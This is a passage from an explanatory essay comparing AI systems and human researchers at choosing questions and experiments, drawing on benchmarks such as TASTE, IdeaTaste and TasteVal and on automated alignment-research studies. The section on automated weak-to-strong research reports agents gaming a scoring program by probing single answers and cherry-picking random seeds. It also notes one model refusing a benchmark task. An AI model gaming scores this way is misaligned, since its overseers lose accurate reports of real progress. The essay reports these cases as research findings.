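| Ready for exploitation | Yes, since programs can already generate materials with a chosen property | Partly, since the work needs theory and experiment at several scales |
| Technological merit | High if low conductivity is what holds batteries back | Indirect, by guiding later searches |
| Scientific merit | Low | High, since other solids conduct ions too |
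| Social merit | Better batteries, perhaps soon | Better batteries, later and less certainly |
| Time (Alon) | One year | Four years |
| Interest (Alon) | Moderate | High |

Both projects lie on the Pareto front, so Alon's plot gives no reason to prefer either one. A laboratory that ranked projects by interest per year would pick the explanation only if it were more than four times as interesting as the screen, and there is no unit for measuring interest.

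The screen's technological merit depends on whether conductivity is the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is stability or ease of manufacture instead, a better conductor won't give anyone a better battery, and most of the case for the screen disappears. But the screen would stay on the front, because no harder problem can displace the easiest one, however little merit it has. So someone has to notice that the screen is no longer worth doing.

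### How TASTE tests models' choices

Whoever applies the criteria has to decide how to weigh them, so researchers testing AI systems on such choices usually use people's judgements as the answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark Anthropic published in August 2026, does this for AI safety research, which aims to understand and reduce the risks of AI. A model is given two research proposals and has to predict which one an experienced researcher preferred.

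Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted these proposals, added some questions of their own, and kept 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them scored the proposals for each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were.

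The first round of scores would have made a very poor answer key, because one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards across all levels of confidence. But when a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed 68 per cent of the time. When the two proposals' scores also differed by at least two points, agreement rose to 83 per cent, though from fewer than twenty comparisons.

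Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. To get enough of them, they also paired proposals written for different questions. One proposal had turned up in 40 of 166 pairs, so they let none appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs.

Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. To estimate how well an expert would do, the team drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which proposal had the higher score. The result matched the label 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. Baig and colleagues think 77 per cent is slightly too low, because people use a five-point scale differently. It could also be too high, because the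 filters were justified on the grounds that they raised agreement among the same ten people.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time. Nearly all the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the experts is probably real, but it could be considerably smaller or larger.

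Fable 5's mistakes also follow a pattern. It scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60 per cent, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, in which both proposals came from the same question. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so Fable 5 seems to have been applying a fairly consistent preference that the researchers didn't share. This was probably a preference for the proposal that answered the question more directly, which Baig and colleagues found that models tended to favour although the instructions told them not to. When the team removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Developers train models to follow requests closely, and they could probably train this habit out.

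TASTE supports the capability claim for the models of August 2026, on one kind of question in one young field. It gives little reason to expect the claim to stay true for long.

### What the experts' disagreement means

The 53 per cent figure is some evidence against Polanyi's view that scientists have a fairly reliable sense of which questions are good, because scientists working alone could hardly predict one another's judgements here.

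Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about earlier work. Confusing text and doubts about how closely a proposal had to answer its question explained another 11 per cent. All of these have remedies. In 23 per cent of cases the researchers made different predictions, for instance about whether a technique would still work in new settings, and an experiment could show who was right. In 21 per cent they gave importance, tractability and novelty different weights. No experiment would settle that, just as another accelerator would not have settled the argument between Weisskopf and Weinberg.

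The test was also hard, because one model had written every proposal and several rounds of filtering had removed the weaker ones. People who can easily tell a good proposal from a hopeless one may still be unable to rank three decent ones.

Agreement between researchers also doesn't show that their scores were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. In this data, a researcher with unusual taste who could pick the successful proposals would look the same as one who scored at random. Alon considers the variety of scientists' tastes the basis of creative science. If all ten researchers had agreed perfectly, they might all have wanted to work on the same thing.

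TASTE supports the argument that research needs human judgement less strongly than its headline figures suggest. Experts beat the models on pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected because an expert was sure about them. On the unselected pairs, experts agreed too little to provide much of a standard for judging the models.

### IdeaTaste and what researchers went on to publish

*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) avoids the problem of experts' opinions by using the research they publish instead. AI agents read the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and propose new research. The benchmark then compares their proposals with papers published between January and August 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total.

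A language model summarises each paper or proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, a search finds the five most similar proposals, and another model judges whether any of them matches the paper under each heading. The score is the share of headings matched across all the human papers, with rarer matches counting for more. Each heading has a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. In machine learning systems, the largest of the four areas, 28 per cent of papers share their problem with another paper and 4 per cent share their approach. The weights are therefore about 1.8 and 4.6, so a matching approach counts roughly two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

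Human papers don't often match one another either. The 2026 papers score between 10.5 and 13.9 per cent when compared with one another, depending on the area. The AI proposals averaged about 18 per cent of this human level, or roughly 2 per cent in absolute terms. Batch size could explain part of the shortfall, because a batch held only 300 proposals while the areas had between about 1,100 and 5,200 papers. But when the researchers gave two models batches as large as the number of papers, the scores rose gradually and levelled off far below the human level.

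Agents that all ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and could see one another's work made proposals covering nearly all the tasks that people worked on in automated research, and most of the methods people used. But the proposals covered only about half of people's combinations of task and method, weighted by how often people used each one, and hardly ever matched people's concrete approaches.

One example involves models made up of many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Fetching an expert that isn't already in fast memory takes time. Human researchers retrained the part that selects experts so that it chooses recently used ones more often. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and add software that predicts which experts it will need and loads them early. Another AI proposal was also to retrain the selector.

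*IdeaTaste* concludes from results like these that AI systems can choose what to work on but are much weaker at deciding how. This conclusion is only partly convincing.

 

Human papers also agree with one another far more often on problems than on approaches, because an approach is more specific. Compared with that pattern, one of the models, Llama 4 Scout, was about equally far behind under every heading. A direction is also broader than a question. In the field of machine learning systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched the specific problem of only 1 or 2 per cent of human papers, while other human papers matched 28 per cent. The models' proposals therefore fall within the right topics, but there is less evidence that they address the right questions within them.

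### Whether departing from human choices is a mistake

A proposal that nobody published in 2026 may still be good, and perhaps better than anything people thought of. A measure that rewards agreement with researchers would then lower a machine's score for being original. *IdeaTaste* itself contains evidence that matching more human ideas doesn't always mean producing better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest marks.

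The objection can be answered with those reviewers' scores. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which was which. Half of the documents were in matched pairs of a proposal and a paper, and the rest had no counterpart. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals trailed the papers by 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success. If unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they should have done at least as well as the matched ones. They did worse, with a gap in expected success of 26 points among unmatched documents and 15 among matched ones.

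This is decent evidence that most of the unmatched proposals were weak, but it has limitations. The reviewers guessed that 86 per cent of the AI proposals came from a machine, against 39 per cent of the papers, so the blinding didn't work very well, and some reviewers may have marked down whatever sounded like AI. The papers also had an advantage that no proposal could have, because they were written after the experiments and could leave out what failed. Reviewers are also most likely to misjudge really original ideas, and an average over 96 proposals could easily hide one or two of these.

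Another limitation is that most of the six models are small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so *IdeaTaste* may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. Within the benchmark, though, newer models didn't do better. The two trained before 2026 reached about 26 per cent of the human level, and the four later ones 14 per cent, even though they might have seen some of the papers during training.

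### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Reviewers' expectations of a research idea matter less once someone has carried it out and seen the result. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford have done this in a series of studies that began in 2024. They first asked researchers in natural language processing to compare ideas from experts with ideas from a language model, without knowing the source. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system that produced them generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

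For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them one of these ideas, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the ideas, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight experts reviewed the papers blind. The scores below are averages out of 10.

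| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost their lead. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be chance, so the study doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse.

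It also shows how little the first reviewers could foresee. An idea's scores beforehand were mostly a poor guide to its scores afterwards, and the AI ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to excite them less once someone had done the experiments. Si and colleagues explain that reviewers of a bare idea have to speculate about whether it will work, while reviewers of a finished project can look at the results. That the AI ideas did better under speculation shows a weakness in the ideas, but also in the judgement of the experts who preferred them, which fits with how badly the researchers in TASTE agreed when working alone. Reviewers' ratings of expected success for *IdeaTaste* are the same sort of guess.

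These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI systems, since the ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The next step was to let a model learn from how its ideas performed in experiments. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns the scores. They used it on two problems, training a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible and improving another small model's mathematical reasoning.

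In one version, the model saw the results of earlier ideas and proposed new ones, some combining the successes and some deliberately different. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics problem rose from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the 68.8 per cent achieved by the best student on a Stanford graduate course with the same assignment. Training time on the other problem fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, still far longer than the 2.1 minutes of the best human solution. Most of the models soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas.

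In the other version, the researchers used the scores as a reward to retrain a model. This improved the model's average idea but not its best one. The model had learned to propose a few simple changes that were easy to carry out and usually worked. That might be fine for an ordinary product, but research depends mostly on the best ideas. A laboratory that stopped proposing anything difficult would look more and more successful if it measured itself by its average idea.

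Feedback from experiments therefore fixes part of what went wrong in 2025. But Si and colleagues chose both problems themselves, and looked for ones with established measures of success. Their system learned which approaches work on such problems, which doesn't tell us whether it could choose the problems itself.

### The drift towards what can be measured

The need for a score may influence which questions anyone asks. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary who judged progress in the Vietnam War by statistics such as the number of enemy dead. People who commit the fallacy first measure whatever is easy to measure. Then they disregard what they can't measure, presume it is unimportant, and finally act as if it didn't exist.

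AI pushes research in this direction for two reasons. Developers train and test their systems on numbers, so problems with a clear numerical goal suit the systems best. Many methods also need a lot of tidy data, which rules out questions that nobody has collected data on. Bisht and colleagues argue that scientists with a powerful tool then ask what they can do with it instead of what their field needs. In the battery example, scientists would run the screen because a program can rank materials by conductivity, and might never ask whether conductivity was the problem. Something similar may have happened with GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. When two materials scientists, Cheetham and Seshadri, checked whether the proposed structures were new, useful and possible to make, the overwhelming majority failed at least one of these tests.

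The main statistical evidence comes from a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, which Bisht and colleagues cite. It suggests that using AI benefits individual scientists even if it narrows the field. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22 per cent fall in their engagement with one another's work.

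A fall of under 5 per cent is modest, and it may not all be due to AI, because scientists in crowded, data-rich fields have more reason to adopt it. Much of the evidence also predates research agents, whose effect could be larger or quite different. Automated reviewers probably won't correct the drift, because reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and emphasise novelty less than experts do (*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, 2026).

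Defenders of AI can reply that human science already works like this. Hiring committees count papers, and funders want results before the grant runs out. Alon complains that young scientists choose problems that will help them publish in valued journals and then get permanent jobs, and that many projects are easy and not very interesting. Bisht and colleagues concede that scientists seldom attempt long, risky problems because small advances are better for their careers, and they give this as a reason to want better AI scientists, which have no careers to protect.

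There is also a case for choosing problems that one can solve, since a field that took on only the most important questions might answer very few of them. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), suggested that natural scientists make faster progress than many social scientists partly because they are free to pass over urgent problems that they lack the tools to solve.

This reply shows that AI didn't create the problem, but AI can still make it worse. A tool that triples a scientist's output reduces the work needed for an easy, measurable project, while a hard one takes about as much work as before. On Alon's plot, the screen moves further towards the feasible end and the explanation of how ions move stays where it is. A laboratory that ranks projects by interest per year will then choose the screen more often, even if its members find the same questions interesting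 as before. A funder could correct for this by setting money aside for questions without a score, but someone would still have to choose which of those questions to fund.

Bisht and colleagues add that human biases at least partly cancel out, because scientists criticise one another and try to repeat one another's results. They doubt that consulting more AI systems would have the same effect. They gave 12 models from four companies published papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated answers from a single model. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from different models to only 3.6. The experiment compared models only with one another, so it doesn't prove that ten scientists would have produced more distinct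 ideas. But the ten researchers in TASTE barely agreed on which of the same proposals were good, and a funder who wants to hear about neglected questions may find such disagreement useful.

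## Choosing the next experiment

After a laboratory has chosen a question, it still has most of its decisions to make. Suppose the battery laboratory decides to look for a better conductor. It can make only fifty of its candidate materials a year, so its chemists have to decide which to make first. When a sample conducts badly, they have to work out whether the material is poor or the furnace was too cool. After thirty failures in one family of compounds, they have to decide whether to try a thirty-first. A chemist with good judgement will answer the question much sooner than one without it.

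Skill at choosing experiments is easier to test than skill at choosing questions, for which TASTE had to rely on experts' opinions. When the problem is fixed and has a score, a tester can give people and models the same budget and compare their scores.

### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets up a contest of this kind for research on AI itself. Jaffe and Sherburn keep its eight tasks secret so that no developer can train a model on them, but they published a separate, unused task as an example. In the example, a researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, much of it menus, spam and cookie notices. The researcher must select 500 million tokens for training a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion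 tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher must also decide how often to repeat the Zulu.

A run goes as follows:

1. The model being tested acts as the researcher. It reads the task and describes an experiment in words, such as giving each language an equal share with no filtering, so that later attempts have something to beat.
2. A second model checks the description. It rejects any that dictates code or leaves research decisions to the programmer.
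3. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reports the numbers without interpreting them.
4. The researcher sees the score on one set of data and decides what to try next. The final result depends on a separate set that the researcher never sees.
5. The cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed.

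Every researcher directs the same coding agent, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then directed the same agent with the same budget. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

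### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs ÷ GPU hours the model needs

If the expert spends all 40 hours and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model never reaches that score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the expert passes that score after 10 hours and the model needed 40, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall multiplier is the geometric mean across runs and tasks, so a model that is twice as fast as the expert on one task and half as fast on another gets √(2 × 0.5) = 1.

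*TastyBench* argued in December 2025 that taste multiplies computing power, because a researcher who chooses experiments well learns more from each one. A multiplier of 2 means that the researcher learns as much in half the time on the same machine. It doesn't mean that half as many machines would be enough, because a researcher can't use the results of one experiment to choose another that runs at the same time.

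The final score is a separate measure. It ignores the time taken, and gives 0 to a deliberately naive solution and 1 to the expert baseline. These are some of the results:

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% confidence interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
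| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. Its runs cost an average of $282, against $9,123 for an expert's, most of which was salary. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six runs of each model on each task but kept only the best human attempt.

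The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7–5.0), compared with every 14 months before then. The final score has doubled at a steady rate throughout, about every 14.6 months. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold while the final score rose by 60 per cent.

Part of the difference may arise because scores level off during a run. Suppose that late in a run each doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to the score. A researcher who is 0.1 ahead throughout will then reach any given score in half the time, which is a multiplier of 2. Early in a run, a doubling might add 0.4, and the same lead would save only about a sixth of the time. Older models finished at scores that experts passed early, where an improvement changed the multiplier very little. Newer models finish at scores where experts progress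 slowly, so the same improvement raises the multiplier much more. The multiplier could therefore accelerate even if the models' solutions improved at a steady rate. The time saved would still be real, but the acceleration wouldn't show that models had suddenly begun finding much better solutions.

They also didn't find very original ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI researchers' final submissions, and it found no component in any of them that was new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' final submissions, 72 per cent of which combined published components with little or no change. The tasks seem to reward both people and machines for recombining known components skilfully.

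Jaffe and Sherburn used only eight tasks, all chosen to give quick and clear feedback, and scoring usually took under ten minutes. The intervals are so wide because a model's multiplier often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the tasks. The tasks are also secret, so outsiders can't check whether they resemble the work of an AI company.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts the course of AI. The estimated chance that improving taste alone would make AI progress faster and faster rose from 51 to 88 per cent. To get this figure, they had to assume that choosing problems improves as quickly as choosing experiments. TasteVal doesn't test this assumption, and the results of TASTE and IdeaTaste give little reason to expect it to hold.

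### Noise and stopping

The experts were still better at telling real improvements from chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. If repeated runs of one recipe differ by 0.02, a gain of 0.01 from a new recipe may be luck. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's chance choices), so it had little way of telling whether a gain was luck.

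Experts also cancelled experiments more readily. In the best human attempts, the expert proposed about 49 experiments and cancelled 5.4 on average. Opus 5.5 proposed 24 and cancelled 1.6, and Astra proposed 25 and cancelled almost none. The difference is partly one of style. Experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into each experiment and rarely cancelled one except because of a software fault.

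Models can behave differently when made to think for longer. In one version of the test, Jaffe and Sherburn prevented Claude Opus 5.0 from idling until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. It began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results and to list conditions for stopping an experiment early. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, up from 1.25. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high, though the confidence interval (0.86–2.18) is consistent with no improvement. So at least some of the difference in stopping experiments comes from the models' habits, which a developer can change.

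Cancelling an experiment is a small decision compared with abandoning a line of research. TasteVal's rules required every researcher to use the whole GPU budget, so the results don't show whether a model could identify when a problem was no longer worth more GPU time.

### Choosing before there are results

In TasteVal, a researcher who chooses badly soon finds out and can choose again. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, instead tested how well models choose before they have any results. Six models, including Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, read seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026. Each model worked on each paper once alone and once as a team of four copies, in which two drafted proposals, one criticised them and one decided the final list.

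At the end of each attempt, the agent proposed five small experiments to test whether a direction deserved a larger study. It set a numerical threshold for each one, estimated the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile it thought they were. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, whereas a laboratory normally runs only those it ranks highly and never learns what the rest would have shown. The agents could choose their own questions within the subject of a paper, so the study also tests, to some extent, how well they choose questions.

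Three models audited the results. They and two other judges of novelty found 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new, a respectable yield at a few dollars each. But only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

The agents' rankings were less impressive. In 38 per cent of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the agent had written down first did about as well. The agent's ranking did better by 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15, so a useful advantage is possible but Kanke hasn't shown one. Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank all the experiments in roughly the order they had written them. The first experiment written down appeared on a list of obvious follow-ups,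 which the models had made from the paper alone, in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for the fifth.

Different models also converged on the same obvious experiment. One of the papers described a faster way for a certain kind of language model to produce text, and argued in an appendix that the method was correct. Two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, each working alone and in a team, all proposed the same check of that argument first. That may well have been the right place to start, but a laboratory that asked all eight for advice would have got only one idea, and repeating the check seven more times would mostly have added little.

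The agents' forecasts were useful, but only about as accurate as those of a model that hadn't researched the proposals. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed the threshold, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while a forecaster who knew only how often results passed on the other papers would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and could read the code. A human scientist who had spent a week on a proposal would usually hope to know more about it than a colleague who had just read it.

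Whether an experiment passes its threshold is also a poor guide to what it shows. Four attempts on one paper tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed. All three reviewing models took all four results as evidence for the same conclusion, which seems right.

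Models supplied every judgement in the study, and two of the three auditors were among the models being tested. When Kanke had another model plant defects in ten completed experiments, the auditors caught eight and raised no false alarms on the originals, so they are reasonably good at finding errors. It is much less certain whether they can recognise a valuable experiment, because they favoured obvious follow-ups too and may have marked down a bolder ranking. The study also didn't test human researchers, who might also have struggled to beat their own first idea.

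### When a researcher took a wrong turn

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a comparison of its models' decisions with those of its researchers. It drew on sessions from January to March in which staff had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The company picked out 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour that didn't help. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggested step was better than the one the researcher had taken.

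Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Each figure is based on 129 moments and so is uncertain by eight or nine points, but the improvement is probably real.

As Anthropic points out, these percentages don't mean that the models had better judgement than the staff, because the company chose moments when it already knew that the person had gone wrong. Similarly, a much weaker chess player could improve on many of the moves that lost a grandmaster the game.

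According to a footnote, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time on another 127 moments, at which the researcher's next move had been strong. Nobody knows how common each kind of moment is in ordinary research. If the figures of 64 and 20 per cent applied throughout, and a share *d* of decisions were detours, the judge would prefer a model's suggestion in 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) of all comparisons. This exceeds half only if *d* is above about 68 per cent, and researchers who went wrong that often would make little progress. But the calculation is rough and probably underestimates the models, because a suggestion as good as the researcher's strong move wouldn't count as better.

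The judge has its own weaknesses. It comes from the same family as the models it assessed. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so it had to predict their results, but it had information about the results of the researcher's choice, which in the first set led to nothing useful. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is therefore better evidence than either figure alone, since every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests that models have become more useful as a second opinion, especially for a researcher who suspects that something has gone wrong.

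### Automated alignment researchers

In two other studies, people set the problem and then gave agents control of the whole search. Both studies concern alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described agents working on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

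gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

A method that does no better than the weak teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as training on correct answers scores 1. Two researchers on the study spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the people had less working time and were adjusting existing methods, but it is hard to explain such a large gap by working time alone.

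People chose the problem, the measure, the data and the methods to beat. In the more successful runs, they also gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. Agents without assigned directions soon settled on the same few approaches, improved more slowly and finished lower. Wen and colleagues suggest that if only results matter, it is debatable whether such research needs taste or just diversity. Their experiment gives this view some support, although people supplied the diversity.

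The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked. Some changed a single answer and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

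In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a larger study in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model, saw the scores and tried again. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

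People again decided what counted as success. They picked the ten failures, the tests for each, the models to train and the budget. They barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers or training on the tests, and disqualified any method that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, some of which will have been lucky.

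The study did test directly whether human guidance helped. Agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, which looks inconsistent with the April result. One possible reason is that the August agents began by reading a survey of known methods, and these failures already had well-known treatments. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods were versions of the same one. Another possible reason is that the August ideas were specific. Wen and colleagues had found that vague directions worked much better than detailed ideas prepared in advance, many of which sounded principled but failed.

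### What fast feedback explains

The agents in the April and August studies could be wrong most of the time and still succeed. Suppose one in twenty of an agent's ideas works, and one in four of an expert's. With 150 attempts, the agent's chance of finding at least one that works is 1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰, or 99.95 per cent, so the expert can hardly do better. With three attempts, the agent's chance is 14 per cent and the expert's is 58 per cent. The expert's fivefold advantage in judgement therefore matters far more when results arrive every few months than when they arrive every half hour.

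Anthropic has an even simpler test. It gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. A timer shows at once whether a change has worked. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. These figures depend on how slow the original code was, but the improvement from one model to the next is clear.

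Fast feedback doesn't fully explain the models' performance, though. In TasteVal the experts had the same feedback and GPU time as the models, and Opus 5.5 still reached their scores sooner. The capability claim therefore looks false for choosing experiments on problems that can be scored quickly and clearly, at least in AI research. The learning claim looks weak there too, since models have evidently learned this skill from some signal, and every scored problem gives developers another signal to train on.

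There is much less evidence about tasks where the score is hidden. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the researcher could see neither the scoring rule nor any scores. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, both falls could be due to chance. The experts never tried these versions, so their performance might have fallen as much.

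Slow feedback is a different difficulty, and Chen and colleagues expect it in their own field. Some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and an automated researcher could not test hundreds of remedies for them. It would need to judge what to try first, when to stop an experiment early, and which quick measurements predict the slow ones. Feedback is already slow in much of chemistry and nearly all of medicine. A clinical trial of ripasudil for dry macular degeneration would take years, so its designers could not run 150 of them.

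When trials are scarce, a researcher has to predict results instead of waiting for them. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models do this by asking them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks. A naive forecast is that each experiment will score the same as the previous one. Models have closed about half the gap between that forecast's error and the smallest error that random variation allows, and on the present trend would close 90 per cent of it by about October 2030. But the models could see the scores of at least two earlier experiments from the same run, and a chemist choosing the first of the year's fifty syntheses may have no such scores.

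## Recognising that a result matters

Every experiment in TasteVal ended in a score, so the researchers never had to work out whether the outcome was good. Most research is less convenient. Somebody looks at a dish of bacteria or a line on a chart and has to decide whether to believe it, whether it is odd, and whether to spend the next five years on it. These are separate judgements:

- **Soundness:** does the result reflect the thing under study, and not chance, a mistake or faulty equipment?
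- **Surprise:** how unlikely was the result, given what the researcher already believed?
- **Importance:** would the result change what scientists believe or what people can do?

A sound result can be important without being surprising, as when a large trial confirms that a vaccine works as well as everyone expected. A laboratory's discovery that its oven runs eleven degrees hot is also sound, and may well surprise the laboratory's owners, but hardly anyone else needs to know about it.

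### The spoiled dish

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, returned from holiday and sorted through some old culture dishes. Mould had contaminated one of them, and the staphylococcus colonies near it had turned transparent. An automated pipeline that photographs dishes and discards contaminated ones would have discarded this one. That would have been correct by the pipeline's standard, since the dish was no longer useful for studying staphylococcus.

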